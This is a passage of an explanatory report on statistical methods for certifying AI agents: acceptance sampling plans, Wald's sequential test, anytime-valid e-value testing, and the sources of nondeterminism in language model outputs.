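- To describe a failure rate in a report or chart, use the two-sided Wilson interval and give the number of failures and tests beside it.
- Do not use the Wald interval when failures are rare. When there are plenty of failures and successes, it gives nearly the same answer as Wilson, so there is little reason to prefer it.

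These recommendations assume one run per test case and a number of tests fixed in advance. Otherwise the intervals have to be wider.

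## Acceptance sampling plans borrowed from manufacturing

A zero-failure test protects customers from bad agents but rejects many good ones. Manufacturers have the same problem with deliveries of parts. Since the 1920s they have dealt with it by deciding before inspection how many items to test and how many defects to tolerate. Choosing the two numbers together lets them limit both false approval and false rejection.

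### How a factory judges a lot

A lot is a batch of items that the customer accepts or rejects as a whole. An inspector draws n items at random, counts the defective ones, and accepts the lot if at most c are defective. Statisticians call this an (n, c) plan, and c is the acceptance number. The refund agent's test of 299 runs without a failure was a (299, 0) plan.

If a large lot has a share p of defective items, the probability of accepting it is the sum of the binomial probabilities of 0 to c defects:

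P(accept) = Σ C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, for x = 0, 1, …, c

The operating characteristic curve plots this probability against p. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* calculates it for a (52, 3) plan, which accepts 99.8% of lots with 1% defective items, 74% of lots with 5%, and 22% of lots with 10%. An ideal curve would drop straight from 100% to zero at the permitted defect rate, but inspectors can achieve that only by checking every item.

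To design a plan, the producer and the customer choose two points on the curve. The first is at the acceptable quality level (AQL), a defect rate low enough that the producer expects lots to pass nearly every time. The second is at the lot tolerance percent defective (LTPD), a defect rate so high that the customer wants lots to pass very rarely. They then set the producer's risk, which is the chance of rejecting a lot at the AQL, and the consumer's risk, which is the chance of accepting a lot at the LTPD. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% and 10% as the standard values for the two risks.

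Regulators sometimes set both points. *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* (2021) describes the European rule for measuring instruments. The share of instruments out of specification must be below 1% at the point where a batch has a 95% chance of passing, and below 7% at the point where it has a 5% chance.

### From Bell Laboratories to ISO 2859-1

According to *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994), factories before the Second World War usually inspected every item or a fixed share, such as 10%. A fixed share gives poor protection when lots are small. If five items in a lot of 100 are defective, a 10% sample misses all of them 58% of the time. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig of Bell Laboratories developed tables of better plans, which the telephone manufacturer Western Electric introduced in the 1920s.

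The US Army published its own tables in 1942. According to NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan*, these were combined with work by the Navy and Columbia University in 1950 to become a military standard, MIL-STD-105A. The American National Standards Institute adopted a later version in 1971 as Z1.4, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) did so in 1974 as ISO 2859. The Pentagon canceled the military standard in 1995, but the civilian versions remain in use.

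The current edition of the international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, is the third, published in January 2026. It adds a procedure for skipping inspection of some lots when a producer has a good record, and it replaces the printed operating characteristic curves with instructions for calculating them. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, reports that a revision of the American standard is planned to follow.

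### A plan for the refund agent

Suppose the refund company wants at least a 95% chance of approving an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, and at least a 95% chance of rejecting one that fails 2% of the time. For each acceptance number, it can find the smallest number of tests that keeps the chance of approving the 2% agent at or below 5%, then check how often the 0.5% agent would pass.

| Failures allowed | Tests needed to reject a 2% agent 95% of the time | Chance that a 0.5% agent passes |
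|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 47% |
| 1 | 236 | 67% |
| 2 | 313 | 79% |
| 3 | 386 | 87% |
| 4 | 456 | 92% |
| 5 | 523 | 95% |

The smallest plan that meets both conditions is therefore (523, 5). With five failures allowed, only 523 tests will work, because at 522 the agent with a 2% failure rate passes slightly more than 5% of the time, and at 524 the agent with a 0.5% failure rate passes slightly less than 95% of the time. The Poisson approximation, a common shortcut for rare events, misses this plan and gives 593 tests with six failures allowed.

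The next table compares the plan's operating characteristic curve with that of the zero-failure plan that has the same 5% risk at a failure rate of 2%.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing (523, 5) | Chance of passing (149, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 0.25% | 99.8% | 69% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 47% |
| 0.75% | 80% | 33% |
| 1% | 58% | 22% |
| 1.5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% |
| 3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

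The extra 374 tests double the chance that an agent with a 0.5% failure rate passes. They are worth paying for if good agents are expensive to build or replace. If the company has many candidates and testing is expensive, it may prefer the short plan, even though that plan rejects half of the good agents.

An agent that fails 1% of the time passes the longer plan more often than not. Passing shows that an agent probably fails less than 2% of the time, but not that it meets the company's original 1% target. With five failures in 523 tests, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate is just under 2%. The company has to decide whether 1% is the rate it hopes for or the highest it will accept.

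If a team lowers the unacceptable failure rate from 2% to 1% and still wants a 95% chance of approving an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, the smallest plan is 3,137 tests with up to 22 failures allowed. This is six times as many tests, because the unacceptable rate is now much closer to the acceptable one. *Attribute Sampling Plans* has a similar example for a lot of 500 parts with an acceptable defect rate of 5%. Lowering the unacceptable rate from 15% to 8% raises the sample from 51 parts to 226.

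### Double sampling

Testers can usually tell that an agent is very good or very bad well before the 523rd test. Under a double sampling plan, they run a first sample of tests and approve the agent if it fails few of them or reject it if it fails many. They run a second sample only if the number of failures is in between, and then judge the agent on both samples together.

One such plan for the refund agent has two samples of 335 tests each. The company approves the agent after the first sample if it fails at most two tests, and rejects it if it fails six or more. After three, four or five failures, the company runs the second sample and approves the agent if it fails at most six of all 670 tests. An agent with a 0.5% failure rate is approved 95.5% of the time and one with a 2% failure rate 4.7% of the time, so both risks are slightly lower than under the single plan.

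| True failure rate | Tests under the single plan | Average tests under the double plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 523 | 412 |
| 1% | 523 | 512 |
| 2% | 523 | 436 |

Double sampling needs about a fifth fewer tests on average for a good agent, but almost no fewer for one between the two limits. The company also has to prepare 670 test cases in case it needs them. *Attribute Sampling Plans* warns that double sampling is hard to use when results take days, as in food safety testing. That is rarely a problem with an agent unless people have to grade its runs. Plans that check the failure count after every test can reduce the number of tests further.

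A separate standard, ISO 28592 (2017), tabulates double sampling plans by both an acceptable and an unacceptable defect rate. Two or more defects in the first sample lead to rejection. Exactly one leads to a second sample, which must have no defects for acceptance.

### What the standard tables would approve

A company might look up a sampling plan instead of calculating one. In ISO 2859-1 and its American counterpart, the plan depends on the lot size, an inspection level and an acceptance quality limit (AQL). In a worked example by the quality-control blogger Jaw, a lot of 500 items with an AQL of 1% requires a sample of 50 and allows one defect. An agent that fails 2% of the time would pass this test 74% of the time, so a pass doesn't show that the failure rate is below 1%, as someone who takes the AQL for a maximum failure rate could assume.

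A sampling plan can accept lots that are worse than its acceptable quality level (AQL). Richter and Lorber list protection for the producer against having good lots rejected as one of the features of the Army's 1942 tables. The Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the last version of the military standard, defines the AQL as the worst average quality that is still satisfactory over a continuing series of lots. It warns that the AQL alone does not determine how likely any one lot is to be accepted or rejected.

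A lower AQL helps, but less than one might expect from the number. tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026), an engineer's proposal to apply these methods to the work of AI agents, gives 0.1% as a possible AQL for wrong refund decisions. In the military tables, the smallest sample for that level is 125, with no defects allowed. For an AQL of 0.04%, *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) gives a sample of 315, again with no defects allowed.

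| AQL | Plan | Chance that a 1% agent passes | Chance that a 2% agent passes | Highest 95% upper bound for an approved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | (50, 1) | 91% | 74% | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | (125, 0) | 28% | 8% | 2.4% |
| 0.04% | (315, 0) | 4% | 0.2% | 0.95% |

Of these three plans, only the one for an AQL of 0.04% gives the refund company 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

The tables protect the customer mainly through rules that tighten inspection after bad lots, which work only over a long series of lots. A new agent awaiting its first approval has no such series. For an isolated lot, the Department of Defense tells users to check the operating characteristic curve or choose a plan from separate tables based on the worst quality the customer will tolerate. For an agent, calculating the plan from two failure rates serves the same purpose without requiring an invented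 lot size.

The Pentagon eventually turned against AQLs for a different reason. Richter and Lorber report that the term gave Congress and the public the impression that the military was willing to pay for defective goods. In 1987 the Office of the Secretary of Defense ordered AQLs out of military specifications and allowed only plans that accept a lot only if the sample has no defects. It gave little guidance on how to use these plans, and many contractors and government inspectors went back to checking every item.

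The (523, 5) plan is less likely than (149, 0) to approve an agent that fails 3% of the time. A company may still feel the same pressure to demand a perfect score, since "approved with five failures" sounds careless.

### What corresponds to a lot

An inspector can find out exactly how many items in a lot are defective by checking every one, because they all already exist. An agent keeps making new decisions for as long as the company uses it, so no test before release can cover them all.

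*Types of Sampling Plans*, from SAS's documentation for its statistics software, distinguishes these two cases. For a single finite lot, the probability of acceptance follows the hypergeometric distribution, which accounts for the lot shrinking as items are drawn. For a process that keeps producing items, it follows the binomial distribution. Approving an agent before release is a decision about a process, so the binomial calculations above apply. The process is one fixed combination of model, instructions and tools, handling one population of requests.

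Work that the agent has already done can form a real lot. A post on tianpan.co suggests batches such as a day's 500 summaries of support tickets, and warns against mixing the output of different workflows, because each has its own defect rate. If a sample has too many defects, people review the whole batch, as factories do with rejected lots. The post contrasts this with current practice, citing a study in which 61% of agent-written code changes to popular open-source projects had no recorded review.

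Reviewing rejected batches gives a guarantee that a test before release cannot. Suppose the refund company groups its agent's decisions into batches of 500, checks 50 of each, and reviews the other 450 whenever it finds more than one error. If reviewers correct every error they see, the average share of wrong decisions that remain is

P(accept) · p · (N − n)/N

where N is the batch size. This average is low when the agent is good, and low again when the agent is so bad that people review nearly everything. It peaks at 1.5%, when the agent's own failure rate is about 3.2%. So even a weak (50, 1) plan keeps the long-run average at or below 1.5%, although individual batches can be worse. The cost depends on the agent. At a failure rate of 1%, people check 90 decisions per batch on average, and at 3% they check 250.

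This works only if the company can hold the decisions until the check is finished. The military standard requires contractors to keep each lot intact in storage. A refund that has reached a customer's bank account is hard to take back, so the company would have to delay refunds or accept that the check will come too late for some errors. Code changes and draft documents are easier to hold.

### Switching to reduced testing

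The standards adjust the amount of inspection to the producer's record. Under the 1989 military version, inspection becomes stricter when inspectors reject two of five or fewer consecutive lots, and returns to normal after they accept five in a row. If they reject five lots during stricter inspection, sampling stops until the producer has fixed the problem. Inspectors may take smaller samples after accepting at least ten lots if the total number of defects is low and production is steady.

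In its summary of the new edition, ISO says its scheme is meant to put "economic and psychological pressure" on producers. A supplier with a good record pays less for inspection, and one whose quality slips has its lots returned. The same incentive could work on a vendor that supplies an agent, but the savings depend on past lots being a good guide to the next one. ISO therefore limits the scheme to lots from one producer using one production process.

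An update to an agent can suddenly break this condition, and Liang warns that the resulting decline may go unnoticed. If a vendor replaces the model behind the refund agent, ten accepted batches from the old model are weak evidence about the new one, so the company should repeat the approval test.

Unannounced changes are harder to handle. Suppose the agent's failure rate jumps from 0.5% to 3%, and the company checks one batch of 500 decisions a week with the (50, 1) plan. The agent now makes about 15 wrong decisions a week, but each batch still has a 56% chance of passing. On average, the first rejection comes in the second or third week, and the rule for stricter inspection takes nearly five weeks to apply. If the company were allowed to skip inspecting half of its batches, chosen at random, the average wait for the first rejection would double to four and a half weeks.

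Reduced testing is defensible when the company controls the agent's version and can confirm that nothing has changed. If a vendor updates its models without notice, a long clean record is a poor reason to test less. The company can still save money without reducing the sample size, for example by automating the checks.

### Current uses and proposals for language models

In language model work, acceptance sampling fits finished datasets most naturally because they are finite lots. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies single, double and sequential plans to labeled datasets. According to the paper, people who check labels usually inspect a subset without justifying its size. Its simulations compare the hypergeometric and binomial versions of each plan.

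Other recent proposals certify a model or agent with a hypothesis test or a confidence bound instead of a sampling table. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) presumes that a language model's failure rate exceeds the user's tolerance, and certifies the model only if a test rejects that hypothesis. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas an AQL table is designed to pass good producers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proposes basing deployment decisions on a reliability level with a one-sided 95% lower bound. Across five models and five benchmarks, the levels ranged from 66.5% to 96.8%.

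Both proposals limit the chance of approving a bad agent. The calculation behind (523, 5) also gives the number of tests a company needs for a good agent to pass most of the time.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) also applied a zero-failure plan to agent-written software. Five agent systems wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed all 200 acceptance cases. The pass rate was 78% for Python, 74% for Rust and 57% for Pascal. A program that fails on one in 1,000 random inputs has an 82% chance of passing 200 cases, so the 48 could still contain many faults. The researchers then ran each of them on a million more cases, which is practical for a finished program but far too expensive for most agents.

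## Testing that may stop early

A (523, 5) plan needs almost all of its 523 runs before it can approve an agent, however well the agent is doing. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, puts the price of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15, so running 50 test scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Testers want to look at the results as they arrive and stop once the answer seems clear. Some statistical tests allow this, but with an ordinary confidence bound, every extra look gives a bad agent another chance to pass.

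### Checking an ordinary bound as results arrive

Suppose the refund company has a target failure rate of 1%. Its testers calculate the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound after every 100 runs, approve the agent as soon as the bound is 1% or lower, and give up after 1,000 runs. An agent that fails exactly 1% of the time then passes 9.7% of the time, about twice the intended 5%.

| When testers check the bound | Chance that a 1% agent passes |
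|---|---|
| Once, after 299 runs | 5.0% |
| After every 100 runs, up to 1,000 | 9.7% |
| After every run, up to 1,000 | 12% |
| After every run, up to 2,000 | 17% |

Each later check passes some agents that failed the first check and whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit, as in the earlier example of continuing from 299 runs to 473.

With no maximum number of runs, the agent would be certain to pass eventually. The bound falls to 1% when the p-value falls to 5%. The p-value here is the probability that an agent that fails 1% of the time would have so few failures. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who keeps checking a p-value will reject a true hypothesis with probability one. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, link much of the recent trouble with reproducing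 scientific results to this repeated checking.

### Retesting until the agent passes

Developers who repair an agent and test it again also take repeated looks. Even with 299 new cases in each test, if ten versions all fail 1% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. Since each test can end at its first failure, developers need only about 1,900 runs on average to get a pass at that failure rate.

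Reusing the old cases is worse. Suppose the agent fails three of 299 cases, the developers add an instruction for each failure, and the agent then passes all 299. If each instruction helps with only one unusual request, the failure rate among customers has hardly changed, but the result looks like the test with no failures that would justify approval.

Some teams rerun only the failed cases and count a case as passed if the second attempt succeeds. If an erratic agent has a 1% chance of failing on every request, each case then has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of counting as failed, and the agent has a 97% chance of passing the 299-case test. Customers get only one attempt, so the agent still fails on 1% of their requests.

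### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which is designed for continuous checking, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). Testers first choose two failure rates, one they want to approve and one they want to reject. After each run, they compare how probable the results so far would be at each rate.

With 0.5% as the good rate and 2% as the bad one, a failure is four times as probable from the bad agent, and a clean run is slightly more probable from the good one. After n runs with x failures, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is

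x · ln(0.02/0.005) + (n − x) · ln(0.98/0.995) = 1.386x − 0.01519(n − x)

The running total starts at zero, rises by 1.386 with each failure and falls by 0.01519 with each clean run. For a 5% risk each of false approval and false rejection, testers approve the agent when the total falls to ln(0.05/0.95), or −2.944, and reject it when the total rises to ln(0.95/0.05), or +2.944. They keep testing while the total is between these boundaries.

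The test approves an agent when the results are at least 19 times as probable from the good agent as from the bad one. The bad agent is therefore at most one nineteenth as likely as the good agent to produce any given series of results that ends in approval, so its chance of being approved is at most 1/19, or 5.3%. The actual chance in this test is about 5.1%.

Once the testers have worked out the limits, they can apply them by counting runs and failures, without calculating logarithms. An agent with no failures passes after 194 runs, and each failure adds about 91 clean runs to the number needed.

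| Failures so far | Approve when clean runs reach | Reject if the latest failure came after no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 194 | – |
| 1 | 286 | – |
| 2 | 377 | – |
| 3 | 468 | 79 clean runs |
| 4 | 559 | 171 clean runs |
| 5 | 651 | 262 clean runs |

Wald's method estimates the average length of the test by dividing the average total at the end by the average change per run. This gives about 324 runs for an agent with a 0.5% failure rate and 206 for one with a 2% rate. The formula assumes that the test ends exactly on a boundary, but a failure usually pushes the total somewhat past the upper boundary. Correcting for this raises the averages to about 340 and 245 runs, still far fewer than the 523 in the fixed plan.

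Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that when the true failure rate is either of the two rates the test compares, no other test with error risks as low needs fewer runs on average. The proof does not cover the rates in between.

### Agents between the two rates

| True failure rate | Chance of passing | Average runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 97% | 340 |
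| 1% | 63% | 480 |
| 2% | 5% | 245 |

An agent that fails 1% of the time produces results that fit neither rate well, so the total drifts slowly and the test lasts longest. Such a test still averages fewer than 523 runs, but about one in ten continues past 1,000. A company that has to budget for test cases and staff should therefore set a maximum length in advance.

A limit on the number of runs cannot increase false approvals if the company rejects any agent whose test is still undecided at the limit. With a limit of 1,000 runs, fewer than 2% of agents with a 0.5% failure rate would still be undecided. Approving undecided agents could increase false approvals, because many of them fail more often than the company wants.

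As with the fixed plan, a pass is evidence that the agent fails less than 2% of the time. To test against the original 1% target, the company would name 0.5% and 1% as its two rates. An agent with no failures would then pass after 585 runs. By Wald's formula, the test would take about 1,700 runs on average for an agent that fails 0.5% of the time, compared with 3,137 runs under the fixed plan for the same rates.

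### Betting against the hypothesis

Wald's test still requires testers to choose a bad rate and a good rate and commit to two boundaries. Newer methods, called anytime-valid, let testers stop at any time, for any reason, even one they had not planned for.

One way to understand a test that may stop early is as a series of bets. A tester starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets against the hypothesis that the refund agent fails at least 1% of the time. Each bet must be fair or unfavorable to the tester if the hypothesis is true. If the tester makes a lot of money anyway, the hypothesis is hard to believe.

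Suppose each clean run multiplies the money by 0.9975/0.99, a gain of 0.76%, and each failure leaves only a quarter of it. For an agent that fails exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.9975/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.25 = 1

So the bet is fair if the failure rate is 1%, and at any higher rate the tester loses money on average. The tester approves the agent once the money reaches $20. After 100 clean runs the tester has $2.13. A failure on the next run cuts this to $0.53, and the tester then needs another 481 clean runs to reach $20. Without any failures, the tester would have reached $20 at run 397.

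The tester's money is an e-value, which Ramdas and Wang define as a test statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most one if the hypothesis is true. An e-process is a series of e-values that keeps this property no matter when the tester stops. Zhou and colleagues explain that Wald's likelihood ratio is an e-process.

Ville's inequality, from Jean Ville's 1939 thesis, says that for an agent at the limit, the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most one in 20. If the chance were higher, a tester who stopped whenever the money reached $20 could finish with more than the starting $1 on average, which is impossible when every bet is fair. The testers may therefore check after every run without raising the risk of false approval above 5%.

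They may also change the size of the bet as they learn more, provided they set each bet before seeing the result. A poor bet makes the test longer but doesn't make a bad agent more likely to pass. If they bet all their money on each run being clean, they reach $20 after 299 clean runs and lose everything at the first failure, so this is the same as the zero-failure test.

Testers who want an interval can run a separate bet against every possible failure rate. At any moment, the interval contains the rates whose bets have not yet reached $20. The series of intervals is called a confidence sequence. With 95% probability, every interval in the series contains the true failure rate, so the testers can stop at any of them. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability of containing the true rate only if the sample size was chosen in advance.

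Like the fixed tests, the bets assume that runs are independent and requests are drawn at random. They need adjusting if the company deliberately includes a larger share of unusual requests.

### The price of being able to stop

The bet that leaves a quarter of the money after a failure needs 397 clean runs to reach $20, a third more than the zero-failure test. After those runs, the confidence sequence's upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, while the ordinary bound would be 0.75%. A fixed plan of 773 runs allows three failures, but the bet reaches $20 within 773 runs only if at most two fail.

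The bet can take fewer runs than a fixed plan. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.25%, the bet reaches $20 after about 740 runs on average. A fixed plan that gives the same agent about a 95% chance of passing takes 1,049 runs and allows five failures. The bet's average is lower because it can stop early when few runs fail, but a good agent that is unlucky may need far more than 1,049 runs.

*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the $20 threshold is also stricter than necessary when testing has a maximum length. Ville's inequality protects a tester who might continue forever, and a company that will stop at 1,000 runs doesn't need that much protection. When the two rates and the maximum are known, Wald's test or a double sampling plan is simpler. The bet is more useful when nobody can say in advance when testing will end, for example because the budget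 may be cut or monitoring may continue after release.

### AgentAssay

Bhardwaj's AgentAssay, a software package published in March 2026, uses Wald's test to check whether a change has made an agent worse. It runs the agent repeatedly on a scenario and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

In the paper's worked example, an acceptable agent succeeds 90% of the time and a worse version 80%. The test has a 5% risk of failing the acceptable agent and a 10% risk of passing the worse one. The paper gives expected lengths of 52 runs for the acceptable agent and 34 for the worse one, but Wald's formula, which the paper also prints, gives about 54 for both. For the worse agent, the formula divides the average total at the end of the test, 2.376, by the average rise per run, 0.0444, which gives 53.5 runs.

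The saving also depends on which fixed test the sequential test is compared with. The paper says a fixed test would need 109 runs, but its formula gives 190. That formula is for comparing two versions when both must be measured. A fixed test of one version against these two rates needs a little over 100 runs, so the sequential test saves about half of them.

Bhardwaj's experiment found a larger reduction in runs. Agents built on four models handled shopping, customer support and programming tasks, with 25 repetitions for each of ten combinations of model and task. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs on average, compared with 100 for the fixed test, which is 78% fewer. But every run succeeded, so the total moved straight to the approval boundary and the test took the fewest runs possible. The experiment doesn't show how often the method would pass an agent that had become worse, or how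 many runs it would need for an agent that sometimes fails.

AgentAssay can also compare records of how the agent worked, such as which tools it used and how many steps it took. This comparison detected changes in behavior 86% of the time, while the pass-or-fail tests detected none. A developer may well want to know about these changes, but they are not evidence of a higher failure rate, since the success rate stayed at 100%. Bhardwaj planned experiments with deliberately damaged agents for a later version of the paper.

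### Choosing which cases to test next

Anytime-valid methods also let testers use early results to decide what to test next. *CELEUS* (2026) uses them to evaluate language models on a large, fixed pool of questions. A smaller model predicts which answers will be wrong, and the method mostly checks answers where that prediction is uncertain and corrects for the uneven selection. It stops when the confidence interval is at most five percentage points wide.

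On three standard sets of questions, CELEUS needed between 3,156 and 5,840 checked answers, 54% to 62% fewer than a plain betting method. In a simulation, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that also adapts to the results, missed the true value 16.1% of the time instead of the stated 5%. Intervals from CELEUS missed it 2.1% of the time.

These savings would help the refund company less than they suggest. CELEUS reduces the number of answers that someone has to check, but the model still has to answer every question in the pool, which is expensive for agents, though not for short answers. An interval five points wide is also too wide to show whether a failure rate is below 1%.

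Zhou and colleagues give testers even more freedom by letting an auditor pick cases by any method. The auditor looks for a group that makes up at least 5% of all cases and on which the system performs below a set standard. One bet wins if the auditor keeps finding failures, and a second wins if the auditor keeps finding none.

This approach was tested on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the weakest of 28 categories. An automated auditor that was not given the categories learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In a separate simulation, an auditor that was told where the problem was could prove it existed with 15 to 25 cases.

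Proving that a system is sound takes longer. The paper shows that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has used up the search budget set at the start. A pass is also weak evidence that the system is sound if the auditor is poor at finding problems. In the simulations, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a real weakness. Because the auditor searches for hard cases, the results cannot be used to estimate the average failure rate p.

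The same mathematics can be used to stop a single agent run early, rather than a whole test. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent step by step, using a separate model to score each action. The monitor ends the run when the scores differ enough from those of successful runs, and it limits how often it ends a run that would have succeeded. On one dataset, the agent kept up to 90% of its original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

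### Certifying one version after another

Some programs now improve themselves by writing new versions and keeping the ones that score better. This amounts to automatically retesting many times until something passes. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for this situation.

In each round, the program proposes several candidates, and the method compares them with the current version on a fixed set of tasks, taken in random order. It keeps a confidence sequence for each candidate's improvement and ends the round when one candidate has clearly met the requirement or all have clearly missed it. All the candidates are compared with the same scores for the current version, so the program collects those scores only once. A second form of the method also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the differences between versions. If the predictions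 are bad, the round takes longer, but the error limit still holds.

The test used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which rewrote its own instructions in six series of eight rounds. Each round compared eight candidates with the current version on 3,000 tasks, for a total of 27,000 possible scores. A candidate had to gain at least two percentage points on mathematics and lose no more than two on general knowledge. The second form reached a decision in every round, after reading an average of 19.4% of the scores. It made no wrong decisions in 384 replays, which used eight random task orders for each of the 48 rounds.

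A common shortcut, which accepts the first candidate that beats the current version on three mathematics tasks without doing worse on a few control tasks, did much worse. In 57.8% of the replays, it accepted a candidate that missed the requirement. With 30 tasks instead of three, the figure rose to 77.1%, perhaps because comparisons on three tasks often end in a tie, which the rule doesn't count as a win. In a separate series of attempted improvements that used the shortcut throughout, it accepted 22 candidates, 18 of which should have been rejected, and the final version was slightly worse at mathematics than the first.

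The guarantee applies to the fixed tasks. Every round reuses them, so a version could in principle win by improving on those tasks alone. To check this, the researchers tested each series on 500 new mathematics problems. On average, the final versions solved 4.9 percentage points more of them than the originals, but one series, which gained 13.8 points, accounts for nearly half of that average gain. The random order of the tasks also matters. When the researchers went through a public benchmark's tasks in a fixed order, 20.8% of the decisions were wrong.

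Wang and colleagues keep the error over a whole series to at most 5%, however many rounds there are, by giving each round a smaller share of it than the one before. The first round gets 3.0%, the second a quarter of 3.0%, the third a ninth of 3.0%, and so on.

The refund company could use the same schedule when it repairs and retests its agent. For a target of 1%, the first version would need 348 runs without a failure, the second 486, the third 567 and the tenth 806. If the company tests every version on new cases, the chance that it ever approves a version that fails at least 1% of the time is at most 5%, however many versions it tries.

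## Why the same agent gives different results on the same task

The tests described so far treat each run as a random draw and work whatever the source of the randomness. But a company that wants its refund agent to be more consistent has to know the source. Two runs on the same request can diverge as early as the first word the language model generates.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position it calculates a score for every token it knows. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. If token i has score sᵢ, its probability is

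P(i) = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favors high scores. Suppose the refund agent's next word can be "approve", "refuse" or "escalate", with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | "approve" | "refuse" | "escalate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula doesn't work at zero, so at that setting the software takes the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, removes the random draw, but the scores can still change between runs.

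Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that the programming model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at 0. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both of its temperature settings.

Many newer models don't let developers choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature and ignores the setting. A developer who sets it to 0 may therefore wrongly believe that the random draw is gone. According to Braintrust, which sells software for testing AI applications, OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 onward accept a temperature only when reasoning is switched off.

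### Rounding and server load

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding, which should always produce the same text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports 80 different answers from sending the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

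The differences start with rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. Adding 1000 + 4 first gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. Adding 4 + 4 first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

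Language models commonly use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which is about this coarse. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 add up to either 1 or about 1.008 in BF16, depending on the order in which they are added. The 32-bit format FP32 gives the same result in both orders.

A model's scores come from very long sums, which the chip divides among many processing cores. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of addition varies because the cores work in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees with this explanation. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the result was identical every time.

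According to the lab, the order changes because a server processes requests from many users together in batches of varying size, and its software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches. The refund agent's rounding errors therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

These errors change the text only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, greedy decoding chose "know" in one run, where it led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and "have" in another, where it led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%.

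Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, which varied the type of chip, the number of chips (two or four) and the batch size. For a small reasoning model, more than 90% of the answers to 500 mathematics problems differed somewhere between set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The standard deviation of its accuracy in BF16 was 9 percentage points on a 30-problem competition test but 1 point on the 500 problems, so the competition test's small size accounts for much of the larger spread.

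The effect on averages can be very small. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,319 school mathematics problems to a model at three levels of server load, again with greedy decoding. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so a company looking only at the average would have missed the changed answers.

### Making the calculation repeat exactly

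Higher precision makes such changes rare. Full FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16, according to Yuan and colleagues. Their method, LayerCast, uses 34% less memory than FP32 by storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between set-ups.

Batch-invariant software removes the effect of other users' requests by adding each request's numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

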